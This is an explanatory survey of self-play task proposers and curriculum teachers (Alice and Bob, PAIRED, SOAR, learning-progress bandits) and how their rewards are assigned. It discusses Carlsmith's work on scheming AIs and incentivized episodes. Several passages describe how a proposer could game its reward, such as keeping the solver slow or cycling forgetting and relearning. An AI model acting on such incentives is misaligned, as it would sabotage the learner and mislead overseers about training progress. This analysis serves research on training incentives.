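# Self-play task proposers rewarded for what a solver model learns

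## What a task proposer is rewarded for, and what counts as an episode

A task proposer is a machine-learning model, or one role of a model, that generates training tasks for a learner called the solver. The solver attempts the tasks, and training adjusts it according to how well it does. In the designs covered here, training also adjusts the proposer, using a reward meant to be high when the tasks teach the solver something. Researchers call this self-play because the proposer and solver are often two copies of one model, or one model under two prompts. The idea goes back at least to 2017, when Sukhbaatar and colleagues had one agent, Alice, set goals for another, Bob. It returned in 2025 and 2026 as a way to train language models to reason without large collections of human-written problems.

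Self-play task proposers differ in whether the solver trains on a task before or after the proposer is rewarded for it. This order largely determines whether the proposer has any incentive to influence later training. Researchers tend to describe all these designs the same way, as systems that propose the tasks the solver will learn most from.

### Policies, rewards and updates

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x, the action is a response y, and the policy π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y given x. A reward is a number r that some procedure assigns to the response. Training samples responses, computes their rewards, and changes the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) so that responses with high rewards become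 more likely.

Policy-gradient methods do this very directly. For each sampled response they move the weights in proportion to

(r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The first factor sets the size and sign of the step, and the second is the direction of change that makes this particular response more probable. The baseline b is usually an average of the rewards of other responses. Suppose a model gives four answers to a maths problem, and only one is correct. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and for each answer, b is the average reward of the other three. Then r − b is 1 for the correct answer and −1/3 for each wrong one, so the update makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

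A verifiable task is one whose reward a program can compute, such as a maths problem with a known final answer or a piece of code whose output can be found by running it. Training on such tasks has greatly improved language models' reasoning, but Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* that it stalls on problems the model never solves. A proposer might supply easier problems that lead up to them. The main motive for using a proposer in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is that good human-written problems are scarce, and a system that one day surpasses the people who wrote them may learn little from them.

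Credit assignment is the rule that determines which outputs a reward strengthens or weakens. In the formula above, each reward multiplies the gradient of one response, the one the designers attached it to. Suppose a proposer writes a task on Monday, and training on it helps the solver do well on a different task that the proposer writes on Wednesday. Wednesday's reward strengthens the output that Wednesday's task came from, but Monday's task gets no credit for its contribution unless the designers also assign it some of that reward. Strengthening one output does affect others, because they all come from the same weights. For example, a model that earns a reward for one geometry problem will probably write more geometry problems. But those other outputs become more likely because they resemble the rewarded output, whether or not they helped to cause the reward.

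Designers can also assign one reward to many outputs at once. In SOAR, Sundaram and colleagues give the same reward to every question-and-answer pair in a set of 64. Each update therefore reinforces a useless question in a good set as much as a useful one. The difference between them starts to affect training only over many sets.

### Two ways to reward a proposer

The kind of reward that takes less compute is based on the current solver's pass rate, the share of its attempts at a task that are correct before it trains on that task. In the system of Zhao and colleagues, one model both proposes and solves small programming tasks. The solver attempts each new task several times, which gives a pass rate p. The proposer's reward is 0 if p is 0 or 1, and 1 − p otherwise. With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right twice earns 0.75, and one that it gets right six times earns 0.25. Other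 designs use different reward curves, some of which peak at a pass rate of one half.

The case of the four answers shows why one would expect this to work. The solver has nothing to learn from a task when every attempt has the same outcome, so a mix of successes and failures is a sign that training on the task will change the solver. Zhao and colleagues define their "learnability reward" as the model's expected improvement after training on the task, but they compute the model's current pass rate.

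A measured-gain reward is based on how much the solver improves after training on the proposer's tasks. In SOAR, a teacher (the proposer) writes a set of problems, and a student (the solver) trains on them for ten updates. Sundaram and colleagues then test the student on a sample of hard problems that the teacher has never seen and subtract the student's score from before the updates. If the student solved 1 of 64 hard problems before and solves 3 of 64 afterwards, the reward for each problem in the teacher's set is 3/64 − 1/64, or about 0.03. If it solves none afterwards, the reward is about −0.016. Differences this small are noisy, so they average the reward over several parallel training runs on the same set.

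The same task can earn different rewards under the two methods. A student asked to predict a fair coin toss would always be right about half the time, so the formula of Zhao and colleagues would keep giving the question a reward of about 0.5, even though the student would gain nothing from training on it. Sundaram and colleagues argue more generally that proposers trained on such proxy rewards can drift towards degenerate or unlearnable tasks. Using the measured gain requires a training run for every reward, and someone has to supply the hard problems used to measure progress, whereas Zhao and colleagues set out to use no outside data.

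Most designers have settled for the proxy partly because rewarding measured gain nests one optimisation inside another. The outer loop searches for good tasks, and the value of a task depends on the result of an inner loop in which the solver trains. Differentiating through every step of the inner loop usually takes too much compute. SOAR avoids this by treating the student's training as a black box and using the measured gain as the reward in an ordinary policy-gradient update of the teacher.

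### Intuitive and incentivized episodes

Reinforcement learning divides a learner's experience into episodes. Whether training gives a model any incentive to affect what happens after an episode ends depends on what "episode" means. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two meanings of the word in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether a model might behave well in training in order to gain power later.

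The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that the designers have chosen to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with a user, with a reward at the end. For a task proposer, it would usually be one task and the attempts at it. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time after an action that training, in Carlsmith's words, "actively punishes the model for not optimizing". It extends only as far as the consequences that can affect the training updates. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can be much shorter than six months but no longer, because no update could have responded to anything that happened after 1 July.

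Designers who choose the wrong unit as an episode will misjudge the incentives. As Carlsmith understands it, ordinary training pushes language models to think ahead, because it favours internal computation that helps predict later tokens as well as the next one. Someone who treated each token prediction as an episode might conclude that there is no such pressure.

Carlsmith's main illustration is a game in which each day counts as an episode. An agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Giving earns far more over a long run, but Carlsmith thinks plain policy-gradient training produces agents that take the point. He calls his understanding hazy and bases it partly on experiments by Krueger and colleagues. An agent that inherited 10 points ends the day with 11 if it takes and 10 if it gives, while an agent that inherited nothing ends with 1 or 0. Taking earns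 one more point in either case, and the update doesn't reinforce the previous day's decision to give.

Carlsmith was not sure that this settles the matter, because updates depend on how far a reward exceeds expectation. An agent that starts on a good day gets far more than it expected whatever it does, so training might still strengthen the habits that lead to good days. An agent that gives half the time has an average reward of 5.5. Giving earns 4.5 more than that on a good day and 5.5 less on a bad day, so overall giving comes out half a point below the average and taking half a point above it. Training therefore pushes steadily towards taking, though a lucky run of good days could favour giving for a while. Carlsmith concluded that one has to examine the details of a particular training process before ruling out an incentive that crosses episodes.

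An outer loop can create such an incentive even when the inner loop does not. Carlsmith imagines a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft, training as they go. The designers then keep only the agent that does best in the last game, so any agent that could sacrifice early games to do better in the last one would have an advantage. He adds that this kind of selection may be much weaker than the pressure from gradient updates. That caveat does not apply to a design like SOAR, where the outer loop is itself a series of gradient updates to the teacher.

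Carlsmith makes a stipulation that bears directly on task proposers: a consequence counts as part of the incentivized episode only if it first occurs and then affects the update by ordinary causation. Suppose a model acts, a human supervisor predicts how many gold coins the action will eventually bring in, and training immediately rewards the model based on that prediction. If the prediction is perfect, the update is the same as if everyone had waited to count the coins, but under Carlsmith's stipulation the incentivized episode still doesn't extend to the day they arrive. He nevertheless treats rewarding predicted consequences as one way that short incentivized episodes could produce a model that plans far ahead.

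A proposer rewarded based on the solver's pass rate is rewarded for a prediction that the solver would improve by training on the task, whether or not it later does. By Carlsmith's rule, this proposer's incentivized episode ends with the solver's last attempt, and its incentive is to find tasks of the right difficulty for the solver as it already is. If the reward is instead based on measured gain, the solver has to train and then take a test before any reward is given. The incentivized episode then includes the training and the test, and the proposer has an incentive to change the solver's weights in a particular direction. If pass rates predicted learning perfectly, the two proposers might write the same tasks, even though only the second would be rewarded for changing the solver.

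### An objection to the concept

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Carlsmith posted this part of his report, called the incentivized episode a confused concept. The commenter objected mainly to the words "by definition". Carlsmith introduces the incentivized episode as a unit for which we can know, by definition, that training does not directly pressure the model to care about anything beyond it. The commenter argued that only the whole of training is such a unit. In the commenter's view, we can know which events do the incentivizing, so "incentivizing episode" would be a better name, but we cannot know by definition what those events will incentivize.

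The commenter's example is a reward designed to produce concern for the distant future. Designers might reward behaviour that indicates such concern or, with good enough tools for inspecting a model's internals, the internal patterns that constitute it. This would train for long-term goals as directly as any process could, even though everything that affects the updates would happen early. On this view, whether training selects for long-term goals depends on how reliably they accompany good performance within the episode. If they always do, rewarding the performance has the same effect as rewarding the goals.

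Carlsmith had already conceded part of this in the text. He discusses a company that rewards a model in the short term for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit, and he allows that training may then directly pressure the model towards the long-term goal. He still classes the goal as beyond-episode, because it extends past anything the updates causally respond to, but he admits that a precise definition would be tricky. As of September 2025 he had not replied to the comment on that page. The commenter allowed that the point might matter little in practice if it only moved Carlsmith from thinking something impossible by definition to thinking it rare.

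The objection succeeds against any argument that infers a model's eventual goals from the length of its incentivized episode. Carlsmith himself distinguishes two ways a model's goals could come to extend beyond the episode. The objection is weaker against the concept as a description of a training signal, although task proposers show that the description needs to be more precise. Monday's task changes the solver, and the changed solver affects Wednesday's reward, so Wednesday's update is a causal consequence of Monday's task. If all such consequences counted, every proposer's incentivized episode would last until the end of training. Counting only consequences that affect the reward for the action itself distinguishes one design from another, and makes the length of the episode depend on credit assignment. For a proposer, one can determine this from the algorithm by checking whether the solver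 is updated between the time the proposer writes a task and the time the reward for that task arrives.

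## Asymmetric self-play: Alice sets goals that Bob finds hard

Alice and Bob first appeared in a paper about exploration, *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017). An agent that earns reward only rarely, say for reaching one flag in a large maze, learns little from most of its experience. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues wanted such an agent to learn how its environment works by playing a game against itself, without any external reward. Current methods for language models descend from this game.

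### The game and its rewards

Alice and Bob are two policies with separate weights that take turns controlling the same body. Alice starts in a state s₀, acts, and ends its turn with a STOP action. In the "reverse" version, Bob then has to return the environment to s₀. In the "repeat" version, the environment resets to s₀ and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. For example, if Alice crosses a room and turns on a light, Bob must turn off the light and go back in the reverse version, or cross the room and turn on the light in the repeat version.

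Alice therefore sets a task by doing it, so tasks need no special notation. In the repeat version, her actions also prove that a solution exists, while the reverse version guarantees one only where Bob can undo what she did. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat version for a task in which a car has to climb out of a valley, because rolling back down is far easier than climbing.

The rewards depend on two step counts, t_A for Alice and t_B for Bob:

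R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

The constant γ keeps these internal rewards on the same scale as the external ones. Alice and Bob share a limit of t_max steps, and if Bob runs out of time, t_B counts as t_max − t_A. In the experiments with small mazes t_max was 80 and γ was 0.1, which gives rewards like these:

| Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
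| 10 | 10 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 25 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | fails (counts as 70) | 6.0 | −7.0 |
| 30 | fails (counts as 50) | 2.0 | −5.0 |
| 40 | fails (counts as 40) | 0 | −4.0 |

Alice gets no reward for a task that Bob does as fast as Alice did. For a task of a given length, Alice's reward is highest if Bob fails, and among the tasks that Bob fails, shorter ones earn more. The reward for a failure is 0.1 × (80 − 2t_A), so each extra step Alice takes reduces it by 0.2, and a task that takes Alice 40 steps earns nothing even if Bob never finishes it. Sukhbaatar and colleagues describe Alice's best behaviour as finding the simplest tasks that Bob cannot complete. "Simplest" here means quickest for Alice to carry out, which is only a rough guide to what Bob could learn soonest. Once Bob can do such a task quickly, the reward disappears and Alice has to find a slightly harder one, so the tasks should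 get harder as Bob improves, without anyone planning the sequence.

Alice's reward depends on Bob's present ability, not on what he later learns from the task. The pseudocode runs both turns and computes both rewards before updating either policy. If Bob never learned the ten-step task in the table, Alice could keep setting it and earn 6 points each time. An Alice that planned beyond the current game would therefore do better with a Bob that stayed slow.

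### An ideal equilibrium and the first experiments

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that under ideal conditions the game would teach Bob the shortest route from any state to any other. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the current state and the chosen action fully determine the next state. They also assume that each policy is a table, with a separate entry in Bob's for every pair of current state and target, and that the starting states cover the whole environment. Finally, the game must be either the repeat version or the reverse version in a perfectly reversible environment.

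If Alice and Bob reach an equilibrium, in which neither could do better while the other stays the same, Bob must take the shortest route between every pair of states. Alice earns zero at equilibrium, because a positive reward would mean that Bob was taking longer than Alice on some task and could improve by taking the shortest route. Now suppose that Bob does not take the shortest route between some pair of states. If Alice ever sets that task, Bob could improve by taking the shortest route. If Alice never sets it, Alice could earn a positive reward by setting it and taking the shortest route itself. In both cases one of them could do better, so they are not at equilibrium.

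This describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one. According to the paper's appendix, policy-gradient training changes policies in small steps and can settle at a point where no small change helps. Bob is then guaranteed to be fast only on tasks that Alice sometimes sets. Sukhbaatar and colleagues offer no guarantee when the policies are neural networks instead of tables. They add that the reward favours setting the single task Bob finds hardest over setting a wide range of hard tasks. In an experiment with a simulated swimming worm, Alice came to prefer one direction and mostly taught Bob to swim that way.

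The experiments, each run ten times, tested whether self-play helped Bob learn a separate target task. The simplest used a corridor of 25 states, where Bob had to get from one random position to another. Self-play worked about as well as giving the agent a bonus for visiting rarely seen states, and much better than plain policy-gradient training. An Alice that moved at random helped at first but then held Bob back, because it never set distant goals.

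In the maze, the target task was to turn on a light, use a switch to open a door, and reach a flag. Agents that spent 20% of their training on self-play learned it much sooner than agents that practised only the target task. Alice's early tasks involved no objects, and later ones involved one, then two, then three. The benefit of self-play depended on how closely the game resembled the target task, in which the light was always off at the start. When the light was off at the start of only 30% of self-play episodes, the reverse game still worked well but the repeat game did poorly. In the reverse game Bob usually had to turn the light back on after Alice had turned it off, as the target task required, whereas in the repeat game he usually had to copy Alice and turn it off.

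Plain policy-gradient training failed completely on the car and the worm. With self-play, the agent did about as well on the car as the best exploration methods of the time, and on the worm it gained reward sooner and ended at a similar level. In a task from the strategy game StarCraft, where the agent had 200 steps to train as many soldiers as possible, self-play also beat the bonus for rarely seen states. All these comparisons count only experience of the target task, not of self-play. In one version of the worm experiment, self-play supplied three-quarters of the steps in each batch, so any saving in total experience was much smaller than it appears from the learning curves.

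### Robots that learn from Alice's demonstrations

A team at OpenAI went further and trained Bob only on Alice's goals, in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021). Alice and Bob controlled a simulated robot arm at a table with objects on it. Alice moved the objects around for a fixed number of steps (100 when there were one or two blocks), and the final arrangement became the goal. Bob started from the original arrangement and had to bring every object to within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its position and orientation in the goal. Each episode contained up to five goals.

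Alice's reward no longer depended on time. A goal was valid if at least one object had moved and none had fallen off the table, and an invalid goal earned nothing. A valid goal earned Alice 1 point if Bob reached it and 6 if Bob failed. Either reward fell by 3 points if an object ended up outside the area that the arm could reach and the camera could see. Bob earned 1 point for each object in place, lost that point if the object moved away, and earned 5 more for completing the arrangement.

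Under these rules, Alice earns the same reward for any valid goal that Bob fails to reach, so it no longer earns more for choosing the simplest one. Bob performed about equally well when the team restored a time-based reward like the one from 2017, even though one might expect Alice to set goals too hard for Bob to learn from without that reward.

A likely reason is that Bob no longer had to discover solutions alone. Whenever Bob failed, Plappert and colleagues used Alice's recorded actions as a demonstration and trained Bob to imitate them, alongside the usual reinforcement learning. They ignored Alice's actions when Bob succeeded, since Alice might have reached the goal accidentally and clumsily. They also limited how much imitation could change Bob in one update.

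Plappert and colleagues then removed these components one at a time. Without imitation, Bob failed completely on every test task. Imitating Alice even after Bob's successes made learning unstable on a task that required flipping blocks. Removing the limit on updates slowed lifting and stacking slightly. Using one goal per episode instead of five made progress much slower and less stable.

The team tested Bob on pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking blocks, and Bob learned all four without training directly on any of them. The team also trained baseline policies directly on these tasks, with and without hand-designed curricula. A policy with no curriculum made no progress, and one that faced gradually more distant goals learned only to push and flip a single block. Even a policy trained with all the hand-designed curricula combined never learned to lift or stack. The team reports spending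 "a decent amount of time" improving these baselines, though a group that specialised in such curricula might have done better.

A larger run used up to ten objects of varied shapes and 256 GPUs for each policy. Bob did reasonably well on many tasks with unfamiliar objects. The test set included laying a table and standing dominoes in a curve. Bob still had difficulty trapping rolling balls, assembling a rainbow from curved pieces and stacking more than three blocks.

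Imitation gave Alice much more direct influence on Bob's weights than she had in 2017, because whenever Bob failed a goal, Alice's own actions became training data for him. Alice's reward still did not measure what Bob learned from them. The training program collected games with frozen copies of both policies, computed Alice's rewards from those games, and then updated the policies. In 20% of games, Alice or Bob played against an earlier version of the other, so some of Alice's rewards came from games with an outdated Bob.

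In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024) later used the same game, including the imitation, as preparation for other tasks. They built Bob's policy from reusable parts and trained a new controller to combine them for each task, such as moving a cube to the other side of a wall. The resulting policies also worked on a real robot arm in the two tasks the team tested.

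### PAIRED and regret

Alice can only set goals inside an environment someone else has built. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) lets the proposer build the environment. People decide what can vary, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and the proposer chooses the settings. Unlike Alice, the proposer doesn't have to act out the task, so the task isn't guaranteed to have a solution.

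An adversarial designer whose reward is the negative of the solver's score does best by sealing off the goal, so the solver fails every time and learns nothing. Placing walls at random avoids this but rarely produces anything like a maze.

Dennis and colleagues proposed rewarding the designer for the solver's regret, which is the best score any policy could have achieved in an environment minus the solver's score. An impossible maze has zero regret, because no policy could have done better. In the paper's example, policy A scores 0 in each of two environments, while policy B scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. Choosing the policy with the higher worst score selects A, but minimising the largest regret selects B, because A's largest regret is 100 and B's is 1.

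Nobody knows the best possible score in a maze that the designer has just built, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second solver. Their method is called PAIRED, for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. The protagonist is the solver they want to train. The antagonist attempts the same mazes and shares the designer's objective. For a maze θ, the designer's reward is

regret = U_θ(antagonist) − U_θ(protagonist)

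where U_θ is a solver's total reward in that maze, with later rewards discounted. In practice each solver makes several attempts, and the designer receives the antagonist's best result minus the protagonist's average.

A solver that reaches the goal on step M of a possible T earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and one that never reaches it earns 0. With T = 250 and no discount, if the protagonist fails, the designer earns 0.82 when the antagonist needs 50 steps and 0.46 when it needs 150. A maze that neither can solve earns the designer nothing, and one that the antagonist solves in 50 steps and the protagonist in 75 earns it 0.09. Like Alice in 2017, the designer earns most for the easiest task that the protagonist can't yet do, as long as the solvers score more for finishing quickly.

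Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the designer and antagonist jointly play their best response to the protagonist, the protagonist's policy minimises its largest regret. Without that coordination, they prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. They also acknowledge that training several agents together may never reach an equilibrium. Two variants that ruled out coordination between the designer and antagonist by having no fixed antagonist performed worse in their tests.

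In the maze experiments, the designer placed the solver, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a 13 × 13 grid. The solvers could see only a 5 × 5 area. As training went on, the designer built mazes with longer solutions. Dennis and colleagues then tested protagonists on mazes designed by people, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. PAIRED's protagonists solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. Solvers trained against a purely adversarial designer solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and those trained on random layouts solved neither. Each percentage is based on fifty attempts, so 18% is nine successes, and the ranking of the methods is more certain than the size of the differences.

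In PAIRED's pseudocode, both solvers attempt the maze, the program computes the regret, and then it updates the solvers and the designer. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) instead puts the solvers' updates before the regret computation. It lists no new attempts after those updates, so the regret still seems to measure the solvers as they were before the updates.

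### Problems with regret as a reward

Regret measures how much room the solver has to improve, and it can stay high while the solver learns nothing. Mediratta and colleagues saw this in a car-racing game where the designer drew tracks by placing 12 points. The protagonist fell behind early and never caught up. After about two million steps the tracks became much simpler, and the antagonist still drove them well. After five million steps the protagonist couldn't get round simple circular tracks that the antagonist found easy. The designer kept earning regret from tracks from which the protagonist learned nothing, whereas a reward for measured gain would have dropped to about zero.

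They borrowed a remedy from OpenAI's robotics work and trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. They also tried a bonus for varied behaviour, because the designer often settled on a narrow range of layouts. They attribute much of the difficulty to the designer's own learning problem. In the maze it must make more than 169 choices before receiving any reward, which makes credit assignment hard, and both solvers change in the meantime. With such changes to the method, PAIRED matched or exceeded the leading methods in several environments.

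Most of the leading methods had stopped training a designer. They generate levels at random or by altering earlier ones, estimate the solver's regret on each, and train the solver on those with high estimates. With no antagonist, they base these estimates on the solver's own predictions of its reward. One estimate averages how far the outcomes exceed those predictions. Another compares the predictions with the solver's best score on the level.

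Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task, with equal numbers of levels from each band of success rates. They found that the estimates tracked the solver's success rate instead of its regret, so the solver spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered. They suspect that the solver, which sees only a little of its surroundings, predicts its reward too poorly for either estimate to work. Training on true regret worked well in the one setting where they could approximate it closely, which they did by using only levels they knew to be solvable. This criticism does not apply to PAIRED's estimate because it uses a second solver, but the estimate is only as good as that solver.

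*TRACED* (2025) may improve the regret estimate by adding a term for errors in predicting how the environment will change. Its mathematical analysis shows that the right weight on this term tightens the worst-case bound on the estimate's error. But even exact regret can be a poor guide to what a solver should practise. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that once a solver has reduced its largest regret as far as it can, the designer selects only levels where regret can't fall any further. Learning then stagnates, although the solver could still improve on other levels.

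Suppose a prize lies behind one of two identical doors and the solver can open only one. A policy built for that exact level would always choose correctly, but the solver has to guess, so its regret never disappears. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) lists this irreducible regret among the reasons why regret is often impractical as a score. Another is that calculating regret requires an optimal policy, which is unavailable.

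Rutherford and colleagues replaced regret with p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate on a level. They interpret p as the chance that an attempt gives the solver a success to learn from, and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the solver succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten. By default, their method runs the current solver on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. The solver then trains on an equal mix of these and new random levels for 50 updates before the method chooses again. In single-agent navigation, the method made little difference to average performance over all solvable levels, but its solver did better on its worst levels than solvers trained by established methods.

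This score requires only the solver's current success rate, not an antagonist or an optimal policy. Later challengers for language models, such as the one in R-Zero, are also rewarded most for questions that a solver gets right about half the time. However, the two doors would keep getting the highest possible score, like the coin toss that a student can never learn to predict.

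## Teacher-student curricula: choosing tasks by the student's measured progress

Measuring the student's success rate at two different times would show that practice doesn't help with the coin toss or the two identical doors, since the score stays near one half. Researchers call a change in performance over time "learning progress". *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) traces its use as a reward to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, and mentions later uses in robotics and in teaching primary-school pupils.

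Three systems from 2017 and 2018 reward a teacher for the student's learning progress. The teacher is again the proposer, but it selects existing tasks or data instead of writing new tasks. It receives its reward after the student has trained for anywhere from a single update to most of a training run, depending on the system.

### Rewarding the change in a score

In the system of Matiisen and colleagues, the teacher picks a task i at each step t, the student trains on it for a while, and the teacher receives

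r_t = x_t(i) − x_t′(i)

Here x_t(i) is the student's score on task i at step t, and t′ is the previous step at which the student trained on that task. If the student scored 0.40 last time and scores 0.55 now, the reward is 0.15. The teacher can access these scores but not the student's weights.

The rewards from a whole run add up to the student's final scores, but learning which sequence of tasks maximises that total would normally take many complete runs. Matiisen and colleagues wanted to train one student once, so they treated task choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who chooses among slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine he plays. Each task corresponds to a machine, and its reward changes as the student learns.

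They tried four algorithms. The Online algorithm keeps a running average Q of each task's rewards and updates it by the rule

Q ← αr + (1 − α)Q

with α set to 0.1. The Naive algorithm trains the student on the chosen task several times in a row, fits a straight line to the scores, and uses the slope as the reward. The Window algorithm fits its line to the last ten scores on a task, even if the student practised other tasks in between. The Sampling algorithm stores the last ten rewards for each task, draws one at random from each store, and sets the task with the largest draw. The other three usually set the task with the largest average and sometimes explore by picking another.

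The first test was adding two numbers of up to nine digits. The student was a small recurrent network, and each task set the maximum number of digits. Over three runs, the teachers got the student to 99% accuracy in fewer steps than either uniform sampling, which picks every task equally often, or the best hand-made curriculum from earlier work. In a second version, where the two numbers could differ in length, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat and uniform sampling did nearly as well as the teachers. The best algorithm was different in each version.

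In the video game Minecraft, the student had to find a target in a maze of four rooms separated by walls and lava. It made no progress when trained only on this maze, and progressed slowly on a uniform mix of this maze and four easier ones. The Window algorithm, the only one the team tried here, did about as well as a carefully tuned manual curriculum. The results leave out some failed runs. In the easiest task, the student could earn almost full reward by moving backwards in circles, and a penalty for moving backwards fixed this in most cases but not all. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how fast successful runs learn than of how often runs succeed.

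### Why forgetting makes a task worth setting

A student that practises one task often gets worse at another. Suppose it scores 0.9 at adding three-digit numbers, but only 0.6 after the teacher has set four-digit numbers for a while. With more practice on three-digit numbers, it scores 0.9 again.

| Three-digit addition | Score | Change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the four-digit practice | 0.9 | | |
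| On returning to three digits | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| After practising again | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 0 | 0.6 |

Matiisen and colleagues rank tasks by the absolute value of the change in the student's score, so a task getting worse by 0.3 ranks equally with one improving by 0.3. Ranking by signed change would put three-digit addition last just when the student was getting worse at it and needed practice. Using the absolute value helped almost all their algorithms on the addition tasks. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) likewise describes learning-progress methods as prioritising the tasks with the largest improvements or deteriorations.

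The student in the example ends where it began, but forgetting and relearning each add 0.3 to the absolute total. A teacher rewarded for absolute change and able to plan ahead could collect reward indefinitely by repeatedly letting the student forget three-digit addition and then teaching it again. A teacher rewarded for signed change would get no net reward from this cycle.

The teachers in Matiisen and colleagues' paper have no incentive to run such a cycle, because their rewards keep the sign. The algorithms take the absolute value only when picking the next task. The Online algorithm takes it of the running average, Q, in which a loss and a recovery largely cancel. For example, Q starts at zero, falls to −0.03 and then returns to 0.003. The Sampling algorithm takes the absolute value of a single stored reward, so either a loss or a recovery can lead it to pick the task again.

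The algorithms also don't credit or penalise a task for its effect on the student's other skills. Practising four-digit addition caused the forgetting, but the algorithm records the loss of 0.3 under three-digit addition. In the version for mixed batches, the reward is formally defined as the sum of the changes on all tasks, but the algorithms still update each task's average using only the change on that task.

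### Measuring progress after one update

Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, also used a bandit to choose tasks, but they measured progress after every update of the student. Their simplest signal is prediction gain:

prediction gain = L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′)

L is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct output. x is the batch of examples, and θ and θ′ are the weights before and after one update on that batch. If the network gave the correct output a probability of 0.25 before the update and 0.30 after it, the loss falls from 1.39 to 1.20 and the gain is about 0.18. The program divides the gain by the input's length, because longer examples take more time, then rescales the result and passes it to the bandit.

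Prediction gain tests the network on the examples it has just trained on, which makes noise look like progress. A batch of 32 coin tosses might contain 20 heads. After training on it, the network gives heads a higher probability and predicts that batch better, but is no better at predicting new tosses. Graves and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, expected prediction gain equals the true expected progress plus a term that grows with the variance of the gradients, so given two tasks with equal true progress, the teacher would favor the one with noisier gradients.

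One remedy, called self-prediction gain, is to measure the loss on a new batch from the same task. This removes the bias but adds noise. Target prediction gain instead uses a batch from the hard task that the student is meant to learn. SOAR later used hard problems similarly to measure a student's improvement. Target prediction gain is even noisier, and early in training there may be no improvement on the hard task to measure, even if the student is making good progress on easier ones. Matiisen and colleagues added up the scores on all tasks so that progress on the easier ones would count.

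Another group of signals measures how much information the network stores in its weights. The reasoning is that a network should store more only if doing so lets it describe the data more compactly, so a sudden increase suggests that it has found a general pattern. The best of these signals, gradient variational complexity gain, requires training that keeps a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value.

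Graves and colleagues compared the signals on three groups of tasks, with ten runs for each. The first group used artificial text with varying amounts of structure, to test whether the signals favoured structure over noise. Most did, although the loss-based signals moved towards the more structured text slowly. The bias in prediction gain didn't trap the student on noise.

In the second group, a network had to repeat a random sequence of up to 13 items up to 13 times, which made 169 tasks. Training only on the hardest task failed completely. Gradient variational complexity gain led to a solution about twice as fast as uniform sampling under the same form of training. With ordinary training, prediction gain and its variants that used a new batch from the same task or the target task were somewhat faster than uniform sampling. Some signals that take less computation, including one based on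 the size of the gradient, were much worse than uniform sampling.

The third group was 20 kinds of simple questions about short stories. With prediction gain, the network clearly learned faster and mastered more tasks. Self-prediction gain helped less, which suggests that its extra noise did more harm than the bias it removed. The other signals did no better than uniform sampling overall.

Graves and colleagues concluded that learning progress is best measured locally, on the samples used for training. They were surprised by how well uniform sampling did. They guessed that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest produce the largest gradients and so dominate its training, even when all tasks are sampled equally often.

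### Rewarding the teacher at the end of a run

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach*, trained a teacher to decide which examples in each random batch the student should learn from. The teacher is a small neural network whose inputs describe the example, the student's overall progress, and how well the student predicts that example. In a test on handwritten digits, a teacher without the inputs about the student was no better than having no teacher.

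The reward depends on how soon the student reaches a chosen accuracy on held-out data. If it first does so at batch i, and T is a fixed maximum number of batches, the teacher receives

r = −log(i/T)

With T = 10,000, the teacher's reward is 0.69 if the student reaches the threshold in 5,000 batches and 1.39 if it takes 2,500. Every step before the last has a reward of zero. The policy gradient weights every decision in the run by the final reward, minus an average from previous runs. A decision to skip one picture in the first batch therefore gets the same credit as one made just before the threshold.

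Fan and colleagues trained the teacher on half of a dataset, froze it, and used it to teach a new student on the other half. For handwritten digits, the student reached 96% accuracy with about 45% of the examples that an untaught student needed. They report corresponding figures of about 50% for small colour photographs and 75% for film reviews. These figures count only the student's training examples and exclude the resources used to train the teacher.

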